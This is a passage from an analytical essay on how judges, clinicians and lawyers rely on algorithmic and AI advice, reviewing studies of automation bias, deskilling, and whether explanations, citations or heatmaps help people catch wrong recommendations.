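The two aims conflict most clearly over age. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges often gave young offenders lighter sentences despite high scores. Adopting the score still raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and following it in every case would have raised it by 15. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that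 following the score strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. A judge who departs from the score because of a defendant's youth may be making a better decision, even if the score predicts reoffending more accurately.

This is a good objection to automatic deference at sentencing, but it doesn't justify every override. In the bail cases that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who released a young defendant out of mercy was pursuing an aim the law didn't allow. Some of judges' other aims are indefensible. Many American judges depend on voters or politicians to stay in office, and they can expect more blame for releasing someone who commits a crime than for jailing someone who wouldn't have. In the Virginia courts that responded most to the score, judges were more likely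 to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores.

Judges could make it clearer why they overrode a risk score by stating their estimate of the risk separately from their reasons for the sentence. If a judge accepted the score's estimate but gave a lighter sentence because the offender was 19, others could challenge how much youth should count. If the judge thought the score had overestimated the risk, the court could later check that prediction against what the offender did.

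## Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Clinicians can harm patients by following a wrong recommendation as well as by overriding a correct one. Many of the nurses and doctors in the pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues followed wrong advice. Like that study, most experiments on the problem use planted errors, which means the researchers deliberately make some of the advice wrong and count how often clinicians follow it. Because the researchers choose the errors, these results go out of date more slowly than measurements of a model's accuracy.

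### How automation bias works

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a doctor adopts wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a doctor misses something the program failed to flag. Reporting a tumour because the program marked harmless tissue is an error of commission.

Some advice takes more effort to check than other advice. A radiologist can check a circled spot on a scan by looking at it. Sánchez (2026) points out in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The software saves no time for a doctor who works through every diagnosis again, so a busy doctor is tempted to skip the check.

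Anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information, also contributes. If a pathologist sees an AI's estimate that 60% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, she may start from 60% and adjust too little, even though she would have said 30% on her own.

Doctors also come to trust a system that keeps being right. After seeing 200 correct suggestions, a radiologist has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, but has had little practice at catching the system's mistakes.

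Human advice can mislead doctors in the same way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount whichever label it carried.

### When the program misses a cancer

Errors of omission may be the harder kind to prevent, because a doctor who gets no prompt has nothing to disagree with. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without AI.

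AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these images less often and more briefly. They seem to have searched less carefully, rather than noticed the cancer and dismissed it. The study was small, and its cases included far more AI errors than readers would normally see.

### Radiologists and wrong mammogram categories

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on errors of commission. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the next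 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category.

| Radiologists | Number | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but even they misread most of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that rated the risk of cancer too high. That kind of error would tend to cause unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

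Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the drop in accuracy combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time without suggestions, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a much larger study from 2022 and 2023, in which 572 clinicians assessed nine written cases of hospital patients. Systematically biased AI reduced their accuracy too.

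### Doctors trained to question AI

Training doesn't reliably stop clinicians from following wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 doctors who took part had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

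Doctors whose advice contained no planted errors scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 11.6 percentage points, or an estimated 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Flawed advice also made doctors less likely to choose the right leading diagnosis, which they did 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

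The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), shows that the score covers all six cases, and both groups had sound advice for three of them. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases where they appeared, the adjusted loss in those cases would be about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, and untrained doctors might have done worse, so the result doesn't show that the course was useless. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether doctors given partly flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

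Much of the same team then tried to reduce the problem with a nudge, which changes how people see a choice without removing any options. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating averaged the judgements of three LLMs from different families.

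Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The effect could be small or substantial, and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light is also automated advice, so doctors who heeded it may have been deferring to three more models instead of thinking harder about the patient. That still helps if the other models detect the error. But they may detect errors planted by a researcher more easily than ChatGPT's own, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, in which case the light would be green for a wrong diagnosis.

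### Doctors who saw evidence against the AI

Doctors in these trials had to spot an error by reasoning about a case, which might be harder than seeing from patients' outcomes that the advice was wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with a computer task in which each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

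The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
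|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor left about ten more of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, which would mean about five fewer recoveries among 30 patients. In the second, doctors came to believe that a useless drug worked, and believed this more strongly for patients the AI had labelled as sensitive.

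Following the labels made it harder to see that they were wrong. In the second experiment, the average doctor gave the drug to 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 of those treated would have recovered. To realise that the drug did nothing, the doctor had to compare the treated patients with the six or seven untreated ones, most of whom also recovered. A doctor who trusted the label had little reason to leave more patients untreated.

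The AI label can't explain all of the false belief in the drug, because people often overrate a treatment when most patients would recover anyway, and no doctors in the experiment saw patients without labels. The label's own effect is the 20-point gap between the two groups' ratings. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels that they didn't explicitly attribute to AI. The doctors' expertise doesn't seem to have protected them, but the problem may be with labels in general, not just AI labels.

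In the first experiment, neither doctors' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought the system was had a significant effect on whom they treated. Vinas and colleagues warn that the task was artificial. In practice, doctors know a patient's history and are trained to follow validated classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. That is usually sensible, since a clinical trial provides better evidence than one doctor's last 60 patients.

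### Dermatologists who barely changed their minds

Some doctors show the opposite tendency. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) studied 223 dermatologists in summer 2023 for *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. For each of 24 skin lesions, the dermatologists used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge whether it was benign or malignant, then saw a simulated AI's rating on the same scale and could revise their own. The AI was wrong in five cases, and the dermatologists knew from the start that it was about 80% accurate.

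The clinicians kept 487 of the 569 right answers that the AI contradicted, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 85.6%. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10.0%. The published counts imply that their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, while adopting every suggestion would have raised it to about 79%.

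The dermatologists gave up a right answer in 14% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it, and corrected a wrong answer in only 10% of the cases where the AI was right, so they don't seem to have been good at spotting bad advice. On average they did move slightly further towards correct advice than towards wrong advice, and the percentages leave out some of that movement. For a malignant lesion, for example, a correct answer had to be above 60, so someone who moved from 20 to 50 after good advice still counted as wrong. Even so, the results would disappoint a hospital that wanted its doctors to learn from the AI.

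The choice of denominator also affects how serious the same results look. The dermatologists abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion 82 times, which is 14% of the cases where the AI contradicted a right answer but 1.5% of all their decisions. Published rates of automation bias are hard to compare unless researchers say which denominator they used.

### Why some doctors defer more than others

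The share of planted errors doesn't by itself explain why doctors deferred more in some experiments than in others. The dermatologists seem to have deferred least, even though only 21% of their advice was wrong, compared with 30% for the radiologists and 50% for the doctors in Pakistan. If doctors became more careful as they saw more errors, the dermatologists should have deferred most. What doctors knew about the system and when they saw its advice may matter more. The dermatologists knew the system's error rate and gave their own answer first, while the radiologists began with ten correct suggestions and saw the AI's category from the start.

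Knowledge of the specialty also matters. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 survey experiment, 50 GPs judged skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but only 10% rejected a wrong diagnosis. GPs who knew more about dermatology were better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. A GP who lacks that knowledge may be right to defer to a good tool, but is less able to notice its mistakes.

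Experience within a specialty often has a similar effect. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that misleading output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant cases but did not reduce that of advanced residents.

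*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result. When software suggested the wrong answer about whether a child had autism, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time. But the published percentages imply that the software was wrong in only about ten decisions, so both figures are very imprecise.

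Experienced doctors may resist wrong advice because they recognise that it's wrong, or because they resist advice in general. In the study by Küper and colleagues, more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI but weren't significantly more accurate, which suggests that some of them were less willing to take advice whether it was right or wrong.

Difficulty could make doctors more or less likely to follow advice. Doctors who find a case hard have more reason to want help and are less able to judge it. But the dermatologists got more than a third of the lesions wrong when working alone and still ignored most of the help, perhaps because a mark on a slider gave them no reason to reconsider.

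Time pressure seems to make doctors give more weight to AI. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The experts did better with AI overall, but it led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. The time limit didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the errors larger. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence was greater under time pressure.

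Rosbach and colleagues treat this influence as anchoring, but giving another source as much weight as one's own estimate can be sensible if the two are about equally accurate. It is more worrying that the pathologists gave the advice greater weight under time pressure, if they did so because they had no time to check it. A hurried pathologist's own estimate may also deserve less weight than usual, though. Earlier research on time pressure is mixed, and some studies found that people rely on automation less when they have to hurry.

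### From planted errors to real patients

Experiments that include a lot of deliberately wrong advice greatly exaggerate how much automation bias lowers average accuracy. Suppose radiologists are right 80% of the time when the advice is right and 20% when it is wrong, which is roughly how the inexperienced group performed in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. They would be right in 62% of cases if 30% of the advice were wrong, as in that experiment, but in about 78% if only 3% were wrong.

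This assumes that the radiologists would respond to each wrong suggestion in the same way. They might do worse in practice, because people who seldom see an error may stop looking for one. They might instead do better, because a real mistake could harm a patient and they can consult old scans or colleagues. The mix of cases also matters. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold for reporting an abnormality when they read a set with more cancers than usual.

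A trial with real patients avoids these problems by measuring the overall result. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, more than 105,000 women had breast screening with either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. They should have been more common if radiologists had overlooked many more cancers because the AI didn't flag them. Some radiologists may still have followed wrong advice, but the benefits seem to have outweighed any harm this caused.

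That reassurance applies to a system that researchers tested carefully. Sánchez also describes a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong would not exaggerate how often a system like this errs, although doctors who see so many false alarms may learn to ignore them. The missed cases are more dangerous if staff assume that a patient is safe because there was no alert.

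Even with a realistic error rate, an experiment may test doctors on a different task from the one they face in practice. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers focus too much on trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task, and so often fail to learn when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a sepsis program predicts who will develop sepsis, but a doctor has to decide whether to order another blood test or start antibiotics now. A doctor who disagrees with the prediction can still find it a useful reason to check on the patient.

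Planted-error experiments therefore give good evidence that wrong advice can mislead doctors at every level of experience, and some evidence about which doctors are most at risk of being misled. They don't measure how many patients the wrong advice harms.

### Losing skills

Automation bias affects decisions that doctors make with a system, but long reliance on one might also make them worse at working without it. The main evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. During a colonoscopy, doctors called endoscopists look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. At four Polish centres, the researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those they performed without AI in the three months after.

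Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 unaided procedures (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other factors.

The study had no control group, so other changes over the same period might explain the result. Sánchez mentions trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the kinds of patients examined. The last is a particular concern because, once a centre has AI, the patients examined without it may differ from those examined before it was introduced. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts. In another long-term study of AI in colonoscopy, researchers reported in 2026 that detection had not fallen, with no evidence of deskilling, though they agreed that only larger and longer studies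 could settle the question.

If unaided detection did fall, the endoscopists may have lost concentration rather than skill. Experienced specialists are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months, but they may have grown used to waiting for the software to mark it. Similarly, the breast-screening readers spent less time on images where the AI had missed a cancer. An endoscopist could probably correct this habit faster than they could relearn a lost skill, though the patient is no better off in the meantime.

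Clinicians' poorer performance without AI might not matter much if AI finds more adenomas and is always available. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre sums up this possible response as "who cares if more cancer is identified". In one randomised trial, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned this benefit. If the gain is smaller than the first trials suggested, a loss of skill is harder to excuse.

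*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The risk may be greater for trainees, who could fail to acquire the skills at all. Experienced readers tend to resist wrong advice better, but they gained that experience by reading thousands of scans. If AI does most of that reading for the next generation of doctors, even the senior ones may be as easy to mislead as today's juniors.

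Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive quoted in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), is more optimistic. He once worried that surgeons who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, better technology lets them handle many complications without open surgery.

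The comparison works for skills that doctors need only as a backup, if the technology becomes good enough to make the backup unnecessary. It works less well for diagnosis, because doctors use the same skill to notice when the AI is wrong. A surgeon usually knows when an operation is going wrong, but a radiologist who can't find a cancer without help won't know that the AI has missed it.

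## Whether showing reasons helps people rely on a system correctly

A doctor who can't tell from a scan that an AI system is wrong might still be able to tell from its reasons. If a program diagnoses pneumonia and shows that it relied on the patient's bones, the doctor has grounds to distrust the diagnosis. Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. The US FDA also called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

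### What an explanation can show

People use the word "explanation" for several things, including an account of how the system reached its answer. For a simple risk score, this account can be complete, because the user can see the weight of each factor and redo the sum. For a program that reads scans, the account is usually a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the answer.

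An LLM can write a justification in ordinary sentences for almost any answer, including a wrong one, and the justification may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. Bokov and colleagues cite evidence that a model's step-by-step reasoning can rationalise an answer that came from information the reasoning never mentions. They also cite a study in which explanations that contained errors made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

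A user can open a cited source and compare it with the answer. The source can show what text the model had available, but not how the model used it.

A system's written justification for an answer can easily be mistaken for an account of how it reached that answer. But users don't always need such an account. A pharmacist who wonders whether two drugs are safe together learns more from the right page of a drug reference than from an accurate list of the model's internal weights. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the system's reasoning matters less than whether it lets the user verify the answer.

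### Doctors who checked CORA's citations

Chanda and colleagues found that 46 physicians were more accurate with help from the dermatology system CORA, and also studied how its cited sources affected them. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with up to five passages from guidelines or a textbook. They judged whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and could then keep or change their own.

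Overall, the physicians corrected their own wrong answers when CORA was right (RAIR) about as often as they kept their right answers when CORA was wrong (RSR). But the results differed greatly depending on whether CORA's answer seemed to have a supporting citation.

| Physician's behaviour | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
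| Resisted CORA's wrong answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When physicians thought a source supported CORA, they were more than twice as likely to adopt a right answer, but they also gave up 15 of the 23 right answers that CORA contradicted. When they saw no support, they gave up only 2 of 25. (They also dropped six right answers that CORA agreed with, perhaps through slips or second thoughts.)

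A passage can seem to support a wrong answer if it covers the right topic without settling the question. Suppose an LLM recommends isotretinoin for a pregnant woman with severe acne and accurately quotes a real guideline that recommends the drug for severe acne. The quoted passage doesn't address pregnancy, and isotretinoin can cause serious birth defects.

Switching to CORA's answer was reasonable even for the physicians who ended up wrong. In disagreements where either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases when a citation seemed supportive and in 50 of 75 when none did. These counts imply that physicians would have scored 87.5% if they had always adopted CORA's answer, and 84.1% if they had adopted it only when a citation seemed supportive. They actually scored 82.6%. They left 61 errors uncorrected by ignoring good advice and gave up 17 right answers by following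 bad advice, but they had no way of knowing CORA's record.

The figures for resisting wrong advice come from very few decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Its cause is also uncertain, because the physicians judged the support themselves and the researchers didn't assign it at random. A physician who had begun to doubt her first answer might have found both CORA's answer and its citations more convincing. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether citations made physicians more deferential overall.

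The test also favored CORA because the researchers used only questions for which it rated the evidence it had found as sufficient, which were under half of their dermatology collection. A newer model would make fewer mistakes. CORA got 93.0% of the benchmark questions right with GPT-5 in place of Llama-4 Scout. But a better model may be just as good at finding passages that seem to support its remaining mistakes.

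Citations may also increase trust among people who don't check them. Chanda and colleagues mention an experiment in which citations raised people's stated trust in an LLM's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care* describes a trial in which physicians trusted a urology assistant, which cited its sources, more than ChatGPT. But the assistant's recommendations were also correct more often (73% against 50%), so the physicians may just have noticed that it was better.

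### Heatmaps and written reasoning

Earlier research on heatmaps had already cast doubt on whether explanations protect people from bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment in which biased AI made clinicians less accurate. The 457 clinicians judged whether patients in written cases had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI's ratings came from deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the age-biased model highlighted features such as low bone density.

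Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The difference of about two points that heatmaps made with the biased models was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heatmaps may have helped a little, but clinicians who saw them with the biased models were still less accurate than they were without AI.

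This should have been an easy test, because doctors don't diagnose pneumonia from bone density. Jabbour notes that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap shows before they can use it. But even a clinician who understands it learns only that the AI based its rating on something irrelevant. The patient may still have pneumonia, so the clinician has to make the diagnosis after already seeing the AI's rating.

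Heatmaps add little to good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

Written reasoning looks more promising in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 difficult cases, some with advice from GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists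 spot and correct the model's errors.

Their own figures give that conclusion little support. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. For those who saw little or no explanation, the rate was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the text around GPT-4's diagnosis was correct. The reasoning group also had better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect when the researchers looked only at cases where every version of the advice was right or every version was wrong, though this left out many of the cases where advice could have made a difference.

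A list of five possible diagnoses did worst. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw such a list gave that same diagnosis at least 63% of the time. Doctors make these lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, so the format may have made a wrong answer look more carefully considered.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Adding written explanations to an AI's advice made people slightly more likely to respond to it correctly, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on how the advice was presented. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The gain therefore came from people accepting right advice more often.

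### An AI agent that shows its searches

An AI agent can search the literature, use a clinical calculator or zoom in on part of an image before it answers. A log of these steps partly records how the system reached its answer and often includes sources a doctor can check. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 315 cases that included medical images. They compared OpenAI's o3, using tools and showing its steps, against the older GPT-4o and o3 without tools.

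In one case, a woman had a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Both versions of o3 started with adenosine, the standard treatment. The version with tools then looked up whether adenosine is safe for patients with asthma, found a guideline against using it, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician who had forgotten about the asthma could confirm the problem with adenosine by reading one passage.

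The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 265 of the 315 cases (84%). In nearly half of those, their main reason was that it cited literature or guidelines. They ranked its final answer first in 154 cases (49%), more often than either alternative. When they rejected its reasoning, it was most often because it repeated itself without making progress or misapplied the evidence it found.

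The rankings show what the physicians preferred, but not what they would have done for a patient. The version with tools was right in only 35% of cases, and the physicians ranked 49 of its 205 wrong answers (23.9%) first. Yan and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the physicians had to rank some answer first even when all three were wrong. The study also cannot show that the physicians trusted this version because they could see its steps. They may have preferred it because its answers were better, since the published figures imply that o3 without tools was right in only about 22% of cases.

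Users may soon lose access to such logs. Yan and colleagues chose o3 over newer models because the newer ones hid these steps. Even o3's log showed only which searches it made, not why it made them.

### When checking is easier than solving

Reasons help most when checking them takes much less work than solving the problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). In the first of five experiments, 340 people had to decide which of four exits they could reach. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

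In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route didn't change how often people accepted a wrong exit, but in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, it made them do so less often. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but it's easy to check whether a highlighted route crosses a wall. Later experiments found that explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to use, and that people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. Over-reliance may therefore be partly a choice about effort, which would help explain why busy doctors skip checks they could do.

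Fok and Weld found the same pattern across 29 tests of whether a person given an AI's answer and explanation did better than either the person or the AI alone. The pair did better in all five tests where the explanation let people verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already published, so the split may be less clear than it appears.

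Most medical and legal predictions are harder to check than the solution to a maze. A judge can't use a list of the factors behind a recidivism score to check whether a defendant will reoffend, because it hasn't happened yet. A doctor can't confirm from a heatmap alone that a shadow on the lung is pneumonia. A question whose answer is written in a document is much closer to a maze, because the reader can check the answer against the text.

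In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked participants to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an LLM's explanation of why the answer was right. The paragraphs let people work faster than the full article did, with similar accuracy. The LLM's explanations also saved time, but people who used them missed more errors. The researchers told the LLM to justify every answer, but for some wrong answers it explained why they were wrong instead.

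An experiment summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) likewise found that explanations alone made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether right or wrong, whereas citations were associated with less over-reliance. This fits the results for CORA if citations help more when they settle more of the question. One sentence can show where a study took place, but a diagnosis usually depends on how several facts about a patient fit together, so a doctor can read a relevant passage carefully and still not know whether the answer is right.

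### Trusting a proven system that can't explain itself

If most systems can't give reasons that people can check, hospitals need some other ground for trusting them. Defenders of opaque systems argue that a diagnostic program that has done well in good trials deserves the same trust as drugs whose workings aren't fully understood, even if nobody can say how the program reaches its answers. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They prescribe lithium because trials have shown that it works, though they still don't fully understand how it steadies mood.

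Doctors have also acted on convincing reasons that turned out to be wrong. In the 1980s, they gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because it seemed obvious that this would save lives. A trial then found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die. *From Algorithm to Bedside* accordingly advises clinicians to judge an AI tool much as they would judge a treatment. Its seven questions include which decision the tool changes, whether researchers studied similar patients, what they compared the tool with, and what happens when it is wrong, but none is about how the model works inside.

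Fok and Weld think that people should rely on whichever source they can expect to do better, and that one unlucky result doesn't make the choice wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, it makes sense for the person to follow the AI when unsure, whether or not the AI explains its answer.

The strongest objection is that a trial shows only that a system worked under the trial's conditions. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. One of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. The model could be very accurate as long as staff called a priest mainly for dying patients. If the hospital began to offer every new patient a visit, the model might overestimate the risk of death for many of them. A doctor who knew only the model's past accuracy would have no reason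 to expect this.

The comparison with drugs is weakest here. A drug acts on the body, which works in much the same way from one city to another. A model may depend on local habits, such as when staff call a priest or order a blood test, and these can change within a week. Doctors also use what they know about how a drug works to treat patients the trials excluded. For example, if they know that the kidneys clear a drug, they can lower the dose for a patient with kidney disease. Without similar knowledge of a model, they can't tell for which patients or in which hospitals it will fail.

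Defenders can reply that hospitals should keep testing a model after adopting it, as regulators keep watching for a drug's side effects. That would catch many failures, but only after some patients had received bad predictions. An explanation could reveal the problem with the priest before anyone used the model. Developers and the hospital's safety staff need that explanation most, and they have time to study how the model behaves across thousands of patients. Fok and Weld, who doubt that explanations usually help with single decisions, accept that they can help with this kind of audit. A doctor could reasonably trust a model she can't interpret if someone competent has examined it and keeps checking its results.

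Patients can benefit from lithium without knowing how it works, but the same argument for relying on an unexplained system is much weaker in law. The argument depends on proof that the system works, and for a prison sentence there may be no agreed right answer to test the system against. A defendant who wants to appeal also needs to know the reasons for the sentence.

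## Lawyers and judges who rely on generated legal research

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. LLMs sometimes invent cases, with plausible names and dates. This is the best-known kind of hallucination, the usual word for false content that an AI model presents as fact. Each citation identifies one case, and anyone with access to a legal database can check within a minute or so whether it exists, so if a lawyer cites an invented case in a filing, almost certainly nobody looked it up.

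A lawyer citing a case that a chatbot invented is unusually clear evidence of deference, because a lawyer doing their own research is very unlikely to come up with the same non-existent case. A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI system, by contrast, may have examined the patient and made the same mistake independently.

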